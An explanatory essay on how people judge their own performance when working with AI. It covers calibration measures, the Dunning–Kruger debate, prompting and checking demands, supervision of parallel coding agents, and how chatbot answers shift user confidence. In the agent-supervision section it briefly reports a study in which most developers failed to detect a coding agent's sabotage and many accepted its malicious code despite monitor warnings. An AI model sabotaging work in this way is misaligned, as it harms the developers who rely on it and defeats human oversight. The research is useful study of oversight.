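# Metacognition in work with AI: how users judge their own contribution, performance and ability

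## What metacognition is and how it is measured

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, by noticing how well a piece of mental work is going and deciding what to do next. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) credits the developmental psychologist John Flavell with popularising the concept in the late 1970s, while he studied how children become aware of their own thinking. Much of the research since then has studied people remembering, perceiving or reasoning on their own. People who work with an AI system have more to judge, because the system also contributes to the work.

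Suppose an employee of a housing charity has to write a report on rents in her city. She pastes her notes into a chatbot, accepts most of its outline, and has it draft four of the six parts. She then rewrites the opening and corrects two figures that look wrong to her. When the report is done, she can ask herself how good it is, how much of it came from her, and what she could have written without the chatbot.

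The answers can vary independently. The report may be excellent but mostly the chatbot's work. She may have contributed a lot by choosing the question and throwing out the weak arguments, yet be unable to write anything as clear alone. Or the chatbot may have produced nearly every sentence of a report that she could have written just as well with two more days. She can also judge one of these things accurately while being badly wrong about another.

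She would also have to check each judgment in a different way. A colleague who knows the rental market can check the report. A saved chat log shows who wrote which sentence, but not how much credit a good question deserves compared with a good paragraph. The finished report does not show what she could do alone, so to learn that she would have to write another one without help.

Joint performance is what a user and a chatbot achieve together, and unaided performance is what the user achieves, or would achieve, without it. Augmentation means that the pair beats the person alone. Synergy means that the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), which reports a test of people answering law-school admission questions with ChatGPT, takes both terms from a 2024 survey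 by Vaccaro and colleagues. If someone gets 12 of 20 questions right unaided and the AI gets 17, a joint score of 15 is augmentation without synergy. The AI helped, but the person would have done better to hand in its answers unchanged. A joint score of 18 is synergy, and a joint score of 10 is neither. To tell which has happened, the user needs a fair idea of the unaided score and the AI's score as well as the joint score.

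### Monitoring, control and the cues behind them

The standard account of how people arrive at such judgements comes from research on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split mental work into two levels. The object level does the work itself, such as remembering or calculating, and the meta level holds a running model of that work. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level. Control carries information back to start, continue, change or stop the work. The charity employee is monitoring when she reads a drafted paragraph and feels unsure about a figure, and she exercises control when she decides whether to look it up.

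Control gives people no information about the state of their own thinking, so it depends on monitoring, and inaccurate monitoring leads to poor control. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students studied items one at a time, at their own pace, and were told to stay on each until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. On the test they recalled 49%. They had stopped studying too early, presumably because the items felt learned, although the role of motivation remained an open question.

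Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that people infer what they know from cues, rather than reading the strength of a memory directly with some error. The inference is accurate only when the cues correlate with whatever determines later performance, so an item can feel learned when it is not.

Koriat sorted the cues into three classes. Intrinsic cues belong to the material, such as how closely two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues belong to the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. Mnemonic cues belong to the learner's experience, such as how easily an answer comes to mind or how familiar a question seems. In his four experiments, participants memorised word pairs and predicted which they would recall. The difficulty of a pair affected predictions about as much as it affected recall. Repetition and longer viewing time raised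 recall more than they raised predictions, so people gave these conditions too little weight.

In an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan, which Koriat discusses, participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, because related words feel easy, but they later remembered the unrelated pairs better.

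In *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, Ackerman extends the same account from memory to reasoning, where people also cannot directly observe the quality of their own processing. Ease is a reasonable cue when the charity employee writes a paragraph herself, because she often understands what comes easily to her. But when she reads a smooth paragraph from a chatbot, the ease may come from the chatbot's prose, in which case it is much weaker evidence that the facts are right or that she understands them.

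### Bias, sensitivity and AUC

Calibration, in the broad sense, is how well confidence matches accuracy. Its two measurable parts are bias and metacognitive sensitivity. Bias is estimated minus actual performance, so a positive value means overestimation. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident the person is on average.

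A common measure of sensitivity is AUC (area under the curve). If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 means that every right answer got higher confidence than every wrong one.

Two hypothetical users, Ruth and Karim, each answer ten questions with an AI's help and get seven right. Ruth reports 70% confidence in every answer. Karim reports 95% confidence in each right answer and 85% in each wrong one.

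| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence | Score | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Karim | 95% | 85% | 92% | 70% | +22 points | 1.0 |

Ruth judges her overall performance exactly right, but all 21 of her pairs are ties, so her confidence doesn't help her locate her errors. To look for the three errors, she has to recheck all ten answers or pick some at random. Karim overestimates his performance by 22 points, but his sensitivity helps him choose what to recheck, since his three errors are the three answers he feels least sure about. Bias can still affect whether he rechecks anything, because someone who is 85% sure of even his least certain answer may see no reason to.

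Most real users fall between these cases. For example, a user with the same score who reports 90% confidence on six right answers and one wrong one, and 60% on the other three, has a bias of +11 points and an AUC of 0.76.

A single combined score can obscure these differences. The Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Ruth's score of 0.21 and Karim's of about 0.22 are nearly the same, although they need opposite kinds of help.

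Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a similar example and complain that researchers often conflate the two properties. Researchers also use different terms for them. Fleming and Lau list "calibration" as another name for bias and "metacognitive accuracy" as another name for sensitivity. Tankelevitch and colleagues also equate calibration with bias, but Fernandes and colleagues use "metacognitive accuracy" for how closely a self-evaluation matches actual performance. Karim's metacognitive accuracy is therefore excellent by one paper's definition and poor by the other's. Koriat calls the two properties calibration and resolution. His results show why the distinction matters, since practice made his participants both more underconfident and better at telling which items they would recall.

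"Bias" has a second meaning. Fleming and Lau use it for the general tendency to report high or low confidence, which researchers can measure as average confidence, without subtracting a performance score. On a scale from 1 to 4, this is the only kind of bias researchers can measure, because a rating of 3 does not correspond to any particular percentage of right answers.

Some studies ask for just one overall estimate, such as "how many of the 20 did you get right?" This measures only bias, which limits how far one can trust the results. Fleming and Lau point out that separating bias from sensitivity takes a confidence rating for each answer.

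AUC also depends on how hard the task is. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets and found that AUC rises steeply as a task gets easier. So if AI help raises both a group's score and its AUC, part of the rise in AUC may come from the higher score. Researchers can correct for this with metacognitive efficiency, which is the amount of evidence reflected in a person's confidence ratings divided by the amount reflected in their answers. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that the confidence ratings reflect 30% less evidence than the answers do. Rahnev found that this ratio removes most of the dependence on difficulty but slightly overcorrects.

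The measures are also less reliable when a test has few questions. When Rahnev computed them separately from the odd and the even trials of the same people, the two results correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials, but at only 0.42 with 50. Many tests of people working with AI have far fewer questions than that. Researchers can still use such tests to compare the averages of large groups, but an individual's score is unreliable.

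### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The best-known claim about who misjudges themselves comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999). Across four studies with tests of humour, grammar and logic, participants in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. The finding that low performers overestimate themselves more than high performers do is now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning explained it by a "dual burden", in which people who lack the knowledge a task requires make mistakes and also cannot see them. For example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising an ungrammatical one. In support, they reported that participants who improved their skills also became better at recognising their limits.

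Nobody seriously disputes the pattern. The dispute is over what produces it, and critics have put forward two statistical explanations.

One is regression to the mean. Suppose a man usually gets 10 of 20 questions right, and knows it. On an unlucky day he gets 7 right but guesses 10, so the researcher classes him as a weak performer who overestimates his score by 3. On a lucky day he gets 13 right and still guesses 10, so the researcher classes him as a strong performer who underestimates his score by 3. His self-knowledge is the same on both days, but the researcher has used the same score both to rank him and to calculate his error. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, note that researchers can correct for this by ranking people on one set of questions and measuring their error on another, and that the effect shrinks when they control for regression.

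What remains may come from general optimism. People tend to rate themselves above average, and they are not good at estimating a total score, so many give a comfortable default. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, describe a study in which Claessens and colleagues gave 2,043 hospital visitors a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but both rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. The weakest therefore appeared to overestimate themselves by about 35 points and the strongest by about 15, although neither group's rating reflected how much it knew. When the visitors rated their certainty question by question, the weakest were considerably less certain than the strongest.

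McIntosh and colleagues tested the dual-burden explanation directly in a 2022 Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. The 151 participants, all students or graduates, solved 48 visual puzzles that measured their skill, then solved 90 more and rated their confidence after each one. Weaker performers had lower sensitivity, as the dual-burden account predicts. But their metacognitive efficiency was no worse, which means they made equally good use of the little evidence they had. They were also less confident on average, and differences in performance, not in metacognition, produced almost all of the classic pattern. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the effect is a regression artefact that reveals little about metacognition.

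That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the confidence ratings show. Weak performers were less sure of themselves, but ratings on a four-point scale cannot show that their confidence fell as far as their accuracy did.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), in which Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with 3,515 and 3,543 participants, none of whom had AI help. On average, people overestimated their score out of 20 by 2.3 points in grammar and 1.4 in logic. Jansen and colleagues then compared two mathematical models in which people start with a belief about their ability and revise it based on which answers they think they got right. In the simpler model, everyone is equally likely to misjudge an answer, while in the other, higher scorers are less likely to.

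The second model fitted better in both studies. In logic, the estimated chance of misjudging one's own answer ran from 50%, no better than guessing, for someone with no right answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. In grammar, it ran from 45% to 35%. The differences are modest, and the models diverge mostly at the extremes, where there were few participants. The simpler model also predicts that weak performers will overestimate themselves, simply because a sensible person with unclear evidence relies on prior belief.

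Both teams find that weaker performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They disagree about whether this explains the overestimation, and the critics seem to have the stronger case, though McIntosh and colleagues grant that some analyses find genuine miscalibration among poor performers, which they judge negligible in practice. The two sides also disagree about what "Dunning-Kruger effect" refers to. In an exchange with Dunning in The Psychologist, McIntosh and Della Sala insisted that they had never denied the pattern, only its value as evidence for the dual burden, and they accused Dunning of using the term for both the pattern and the dual burden.

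Gignac and Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people at every level of intelligence misjudged their own by the same amount. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to the way they had rescaled the self-ratings. Their reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, applied Hiller's rescaling and again found no support for the Dunning-Kruger effect. More recently, *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* reported that autistic participants judged their performance more accurately than others did, and argued that an artefact would have distorted both groups equally. That does not quite follow, because a group with a less optimistic default guess will make smaller errors even if its members know no more about their own performance.

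Anything that brings people's scores closer together will shrink the Dunning–Kruger pattern. If an AI tool raises everyone to about the same score, and everyone still guesses 7 out of 10, weak and strong performers will misjudge themselves by about the same amount, even though neither group has learned anything about its own ability.

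## What a user has to keep track of when working with AI

When the charity employee writes alone, she monitors her own writing as she goes. With a chatbot, she writes less, but she has to decide which jobs to give it, explain what she wants, and judge the drafts. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that this work makes heavy demands on metacognition, and that these demands explain much of the trouble people have with generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

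They trace the demands to three properties of these systems. Flexibility means a system accepts almost any instruction, from one vague line to a page of detail, and can vary its output just as widely. Originality means it produces new content instead of finding or sorting what already exists. Generality means the same system can help with a wide range of tasks.

### One email from start to finish

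Suppose the employee has to email the charity's director to say that the rent report will be two weeks late. If she wrote the email herself, she would soften the opening and keep it short out of habit, and she might never put her aims into words. To get a suitable draft from the chatbot, she has to tell it that the reader is her director, that she wants the extension approved, and that she would rather not dwell on the figures she had to correct. She may also have to split the job into steps, such as asking for a list of reasons first and then a short email.

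This demand arises because the chatbot could write the email in any tone and at any length. She has to choose, and she can only do that if she knows what she is trying to achieve. In a study by Dang and colleagues that Tankelevitch and colleagues discuss, writers found it much harder to give a system explicit instructions than to let it work from their text. To write the instructions, they had to stop thinking about their argument.

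Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email and the first draft is stiff. Her prompt may have been unclear, in which case she should rewrite it. The chatbot may be bad at this sort of email, in which case she should give up. Or she may have been unlucky and should try again, since the same prompt can produce a different draft next time. She can't tell from the draft which of these happened. To choose well, she needs a fair idea of how good she is at prompting and a willingness to change her approach. In another of the studies behind the framework, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked non-experts to improve a chatbot by prompting it. The participants drew confident conclusions from little experience, and they avoided effective prompts even after the interviewer had shown them that the prompts worked.

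The second draft reads well, but it includes an assurance to the director that the delay will not affect the budget. The employee never told the chatbot this. She needs well-adjusted confidence in her ability to judge the draft. If she has written to the director many times, she can trust her sense of the tone. She has less reason to trust her sense of the budget and should ask someone in finance.

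This demand comes from the originality of AI output. Many older AI aids gave a single recommendation, such as a chess move, which the user could accept or reject. A draft contains many claims and choices, and any of them may be wrong. Checking them all takes effort, and Ackerman's research on reasoning suggests that effort lowers people's standards. The longer her participants worked on a problem, the less confidence they required before answering, even when they could say they did not know. The employee will also get little feedback on her judgement. The director might approve the extension even after a worse email, so his approval would be only weak evidence that hers was good.

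Finally, she might have done better to write the email herself. To decide, she has to know how well and how quickly she writes such emails, how well the chatbot does, and how long the prompting and checking will take. She faces this decision repeatedly because the chatbot is general-purpose and could also summarise her meeting notes or clean up her spreadsheet. The decision also depends on whether she can evaluate the result. If she cannot read Welsh, using the chatbot to write a Welsh letter is risky, even if it writes better Welsh than she does.

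Using a chatbot is a form of cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid. In studies of older aids such as reminders, people who were less confident in their performance offloaded more, even when researchers controlled for their actual performance. People who underrate themselves may therefore ask for help they do not need.

The evidence on generative AI is more mixed. GitHub Copilot suggests code as the programmer types. Some programming students spent a long time editing its suggestions and then abandoned them, and some experienced users switched it off because it disrupted their work. But Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no over-reliance among beginners learning to program with AI, so inexperience does not always lead to poor decisions about when to use it.

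### How far the user resembles a manager

Tankelevitch and colleagues compare the user to a manager who delegates work to a team. A manager also has to know what she wants, divide the work into tasks she can explain, judge the results and decide what to delegate. But she has several advantages that a chatbot user lacks.

An employee who has worked at a charity for a year knows that the director dislikes long emails, so nobody has to mention it. Managers can also settle most questions about who should do what by looking at employees' job titles and track records. A general-purpose chatbot has no job description, so the user has to work out what it can and can't do. A manager can ask an employee why a piece of work was poor, but a user who repeats a prompt may get a different result without learning why the first one failed.

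A manager can often guess where an employee will go wrong because she has made similar mistakes herself. But generative AI can introduce subtle errors that a person would not make, so her experience of checking other people's work may lead her to look in the wrong places.

Taking the comparison too literally can make people worse at prompting. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that participants often prompted in ways that would be polite to a person rather than ways that worked. The comparison is a good guide to what users have to do, but it makes the work seem more familiar than it is.

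### Less effort, more monitoring

Tankelevitch and colleagues define metacognitive demand as a task's need for monitoring and control. This differs from cognitive load, which is the total mental effort the task takes. Monitoring adds to that load, but so do many other things. For example, typing a prompt takes more effort than speaking it but requires hardly any more self-knowledge.

AI can therefore reduce the total work in a task while increasing the amount of monitoring. Suppose the email would take the employee 20 minutes to write and 5 to check. With the chatbot, she spends 3 minutes on the prompt and 8 on checking. The job takes 11 minutes instead of 25, and she will rightly say it was easier, but she spends 3 more minutes checking, and the quality of the email now depends more on how well she checks.

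Tankelevitch and colleagues inferred metacognitive demand from earlier research on metacognition and from studies of how people used generative AI, and left measuring it to future research. They list possible methods, such as asking people to think aloud or rate their confidence. Most of these show how well a person monitors their own thinking, but a measure of demand would have to show how much monitoring the task requires.

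Much of the later evidence is self-reported. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Such reports are useful, but an overall rating of effort doesn't separate monitoring from reading, typing and the rest of the task.

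*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and analysed 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, participants said whether each of six mental activities had taken more or less effort than it would have without AI. The percentages below exclude "not applicable" answers.

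| Activity | Less effort | About the same | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling or finding facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Participants were about three times as likely to report extra effort for evaluation as for any other activity, which is consistent with AI shifting work from producing to checking. Even so, more than half said evaluation had become easier.

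Reports of less effort are hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that people may report less effort because the AI supported their thinking, because they left the thinking to it, or because they thought less. For example, a person who barely checks a draft will find the checking easy. Some participants also seemed to confuse an easier task with easier critical thinking.

### When people say they check

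Lee and colleagues also asked participants whether they had thought critically during each task, after showing them examples such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. Participants said yes for 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59%.

Participants rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone was associated with about 30% higher odds, and in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds. General trust in AI did not predict whether participants reported critical thinking.

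This fits the idea that people need confidence in their own judgement before they will question an AI. But the survey did not test whether people's confidence was justified. Causation may also run the other way, since people who check often may become more confident in their checking. Those who trusted the AI with a task may also have been right to, and so had less reason to check.

Participants' written answers support some parts of the framework better than others. When they described their critical thinking, 125 mentioned checking the output against clear criteria and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. Only 30 mentioned writing or revising a prompt, and 6 mentioned working out their goal. However, people may not think of goal-setting as critical thinking. Also, 45 said that putting their needs into words took extra effort.

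The reasons for not checking were partly metacognitive. Trust in the AI was mentioned by 83 participants, and 58 described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as knowing too little about the subject. But 44 said they lacked time. One sales representative, who used AI to save time, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Better self-knowledge would not help much in that situation.

### What conversation logs show

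Logs record what users typed, which avoids the problem of self-report. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used an AI classifier to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It included only conversations with several exchanges. In 85.7% of them, users refined the output over several turns, and in 51.1% they clarified their goal before asking for help. In 15.8% they questioned reasoning that did not hold up, and in 8.7% they checked facts.

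Users also checked less when the conversation produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, as about one in eight did. They clarified their goal more often than in other conversations (64% against 49.3%), but less often checked facts (5.5% against 9.2%) or questioned the reasoning (13% against 16.2%). Perhaps users assume that a polished result is finished. Anthropic also suggests that factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, and that users may test the result elsewhere, for instance by running the code.

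The gap between these figures and the 59% in Lee and colleagues' survey is smaller than it looks. The chat logs probably understate how often people check the output, because they don't show checks against websites, manuals or people's own knowledge, which many of the survey participants made. The survey may well overstate it, because it counted a wider range of activities and its examples may have led participants to over-report some of them.

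Failures can be harder to see in conversation logs when users do not push back. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and used AI models to label the user's skill and any failures. In their main analysis, they found at least one sign of failure in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled. The most skilled users attempted harder tasks. They also objected when something went wrong, so 59% of their failures were visible in the conversation, compared with 12% for the least skilled users. Most of the least skilled users' other failures were in conversations that seemed to end well even though the answer had not given the user what they needed.

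This result follows partly from the labels, because the AI models rated users as skilled if they refined and questioned the output, and doing so makes failures visible. The chatbots were also much weaker than current ones. Still, the finding suggests that someone who seldom questions the output will see few failures, and may conclude that the AI is reliable and that she uses it well.

### Supervising several agents

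A chatbot user can at least read each answer before asking for the next, but an AI agent carries out a longer task by itself, such as writing, testing and debugging a program. Many software developers now run several agents at once.

Agents seem to reduce developers' effort without making supervision easy. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72% that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. Yet half of the 203 respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated this way, by 59%, was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. These findings are all based on self-reports.

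Running agents in parallel adds to each of the demands that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers in their own organisation, most of whom usually ran two to four agents at a time. Developers who work this way have to keep several goals in mind. One participant described working with one agent and then being unable to remember, or even find, the instructions for another. Developers also have to decide which jobs are separate enough to run side by side. One participant found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs in sequence would have.

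Agents can stop and ask for clarification, but this helps only if someone notices the question. Requests for clarification and errors needed an immediate response, yet they were the signals the developers missed most consistently.

Watching an agent's progress becomes metacognitive when the developer has to judge whether she still remembers what she asked for, or whether she understands a change well enough to approve it. Until then, she is monitoring the agent's work and not her own thinking. An experiment by Long and colleagues suggests that helping developers watch agents does not automatically help them make these judgments. The researchers built a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and when it needed attention. Sixteen developers spent up to 20 minutes on six small coding jobs with the dashboard, and up to 20 minutes on six others without it.

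The developers completed an average of 5.7 jobs with the dashboard and 4.2 without it. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of the effort of tracking the agents fell from 4.6 to 2.8. Their ratings of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2. Their sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, and their sense that they could redirect the agents from 3.9 to 4.1. Neither of these last two increases was statistically significant, although 16 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The developers also didn't have to review the code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have caught mistakes.

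Nobody can read everything that several agents write. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, a coding agent produces about 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Three agents writing continuously would produce roughly 20 times as much text as one person could read, so developers have to choose what to skip, and they may skip something important. In another study that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

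It is less clear how much supervision tires people. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) distinguishes the burden of checking quality from the mental strain of comparing and refining many suggestions. It links the strain to "AI fatigue", a term that comes partly from blogs and other writing outside academic journals. Long and colleagues interviewed developers, one of whom called work across three sessions "a little more tiring", while another spoke of a fried brain. These remarks make fatigue plausible, but they do not show that people miss more errors after several hours of supervision.

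Developers spread the work of supervision over time and across agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight that begins while developers configure an agent and plan its work, before there is any output to check. Other developers delegate part of the supervision to more agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), review was the part that developers delegated most, and some then checked the work themselves because people and agents catch different errors. Developers who delegate review no longer have to read every line, but they have to decide how far to trust the reviewing agent. Some developers kept part of the supervision for themselves to maintain their understanding of the work.

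## How AI help changes confidence in each answer

Suppose a tenant asks the charity employee what he will pay after a rent rise of 4% followed by another of 3%. If she works it out herself, she notices whether she had to start again and whether two attempts gave the same figure. If a chatbot gives her the figure with a tidy four-line explanation, she doesn't have those cues, so she has to base her confidence on her opinion of the chatbot, how the explanation looks, and whatever she knows about percentages.

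Difficulty is a useful warning because people tend to recheck answers they struggled to reach. They miss that warning when an AI gives them a finished answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose that fluent, confident output from an AI weakens the signals that would otherwise make people stop and think. Web searches seem to have a similar effect. According to studies discussed by Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people who look things up online overrate their own knowledge, and a fast search can make them more confident that they will remember what they found.

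The chatbot's reply can also raise users' confidence if it is fluent, long, assertive or in agreement with them, whether or not the answer is right.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

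Participants with AI access could open a chat window on each puzzle and ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked before typing in their own answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short rationale in both cases. In all, 1,372 people took part in three preregistered experiments and a small online replication.

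The first experiment had 359 participants. The 121 who worked without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The drop of 14 points below the unaided score is better evidence of this than the follow rate, because it means that some people who would have solved a puzzle alone got it wrong with help. The follow rate alone does not prove surrender, because people often reach the chatbot's wrong answer, such as "10 cents", by themselves.

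After the last puzzle, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 65.3 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it, a rise of 11.7 points. The chatbot raised accuracy by only about 5 points, to roughly 51%, because its wrong answers offset much of the gain from its right ones. If the ratings are read as the percentage of answers people expected to be right, participants overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and about 26 with it. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

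In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after each puzzle. These ratings can show whether people were less confident in the answers they got wrong, which an overall rating cannot. Each person also did one puzzle without the chatbot for comparison.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 77.5% | 52.7% | +25 points |
| Chatbot set to be right | about 82% | 74.4% | +8 points |
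| Chatbot set to be wrong | about 82% | 37.7% | +44 points |

Participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. After Shaw and Nave controlled for whether the chatbot was right, each extra 10 points of confidence still went with 22% higher odds that the participant's answer was right. The confidence averages include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, so they may understate how far a wrong chatbot answer misled the people who read it.

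The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. So people with a time limit and a correct chatbot did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. The time limit did not make participants reliably worse at telling good advice from bad.

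In the third experiment, about half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was 45.5%, against 30.7% in the control group, but they were still well below the 64.2% they scored on the puzzle without the chatbot. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The feedback may have worked partly by revealing how unreliable this chatbot was.

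Across the three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

A 50% error rate is far higher than users would see in practice. Current models rarely miss puzzles of this kind, and GPT-4o gave these wrong answers because it was instructed to. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how wrong AI answers affect confidence, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such errors.

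### Long explanations and stated certainty

Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model does express doubt, and whether a longer explanation helps people judge an answer.

The study's 301 participants read questions that a language model had answered, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the probability the model assigned to each answer, which users normally don't see. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

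The models' hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations did so only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore gave readers little of the information in the probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

The researchers then varied whether the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and this wording strongly affected how far people believed the answer. They also varied the length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. People were most confident after the long explanations and least confident after the bare statements. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with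 bare statements, so the extra text made them more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

Both of those AUC values are low partly because of the study's design. The researchers assigned the expressions of doubt without regard to how sure the model was, so the wording could not help anyone find the wrong answers. When they looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's hidden probability, people's ratings tracked the model's accuracy better. This suggests that people can make good use of stated doubt if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty.

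The confidence an AI displays can also affect how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and hours worked. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI that displayed its prediction and confidence, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its displayed confidence averaged 80.4%. The participants' own judgements were right about 64% of the time throughout.

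In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. Their confidence still moved towards the AI's average confidence, and part of the shift remained after the AI was gone. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made it alone. In the advisory version, participants also rated their confidence in their final decision after seeing the AI's prediction. Their average confidence in these final decisions was about 3 points from the AI's, compared with 8 for their initial decisions.

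How moving towards the AI's confidence affects calibration depends on where a person starts. Someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is already overconfident, so moving towards the AI's 80% makes their calibration worse. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were likewise overconfident but less confident than the AI. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it improved their calibration. In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared once the AI was involved.

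Telling participants immediately whether each answer was right weakened the drift. With this feedback, Li and colleagues found no reliable sign of it in the last stage. But every group worked with the same AI, and most participants started out less confident than it was, so part of the rise in confidence may reflect growing comfort with the task. Comparing this AI with one that stated 60% confidence would have been a more direct test.

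### Advice on open-ended work

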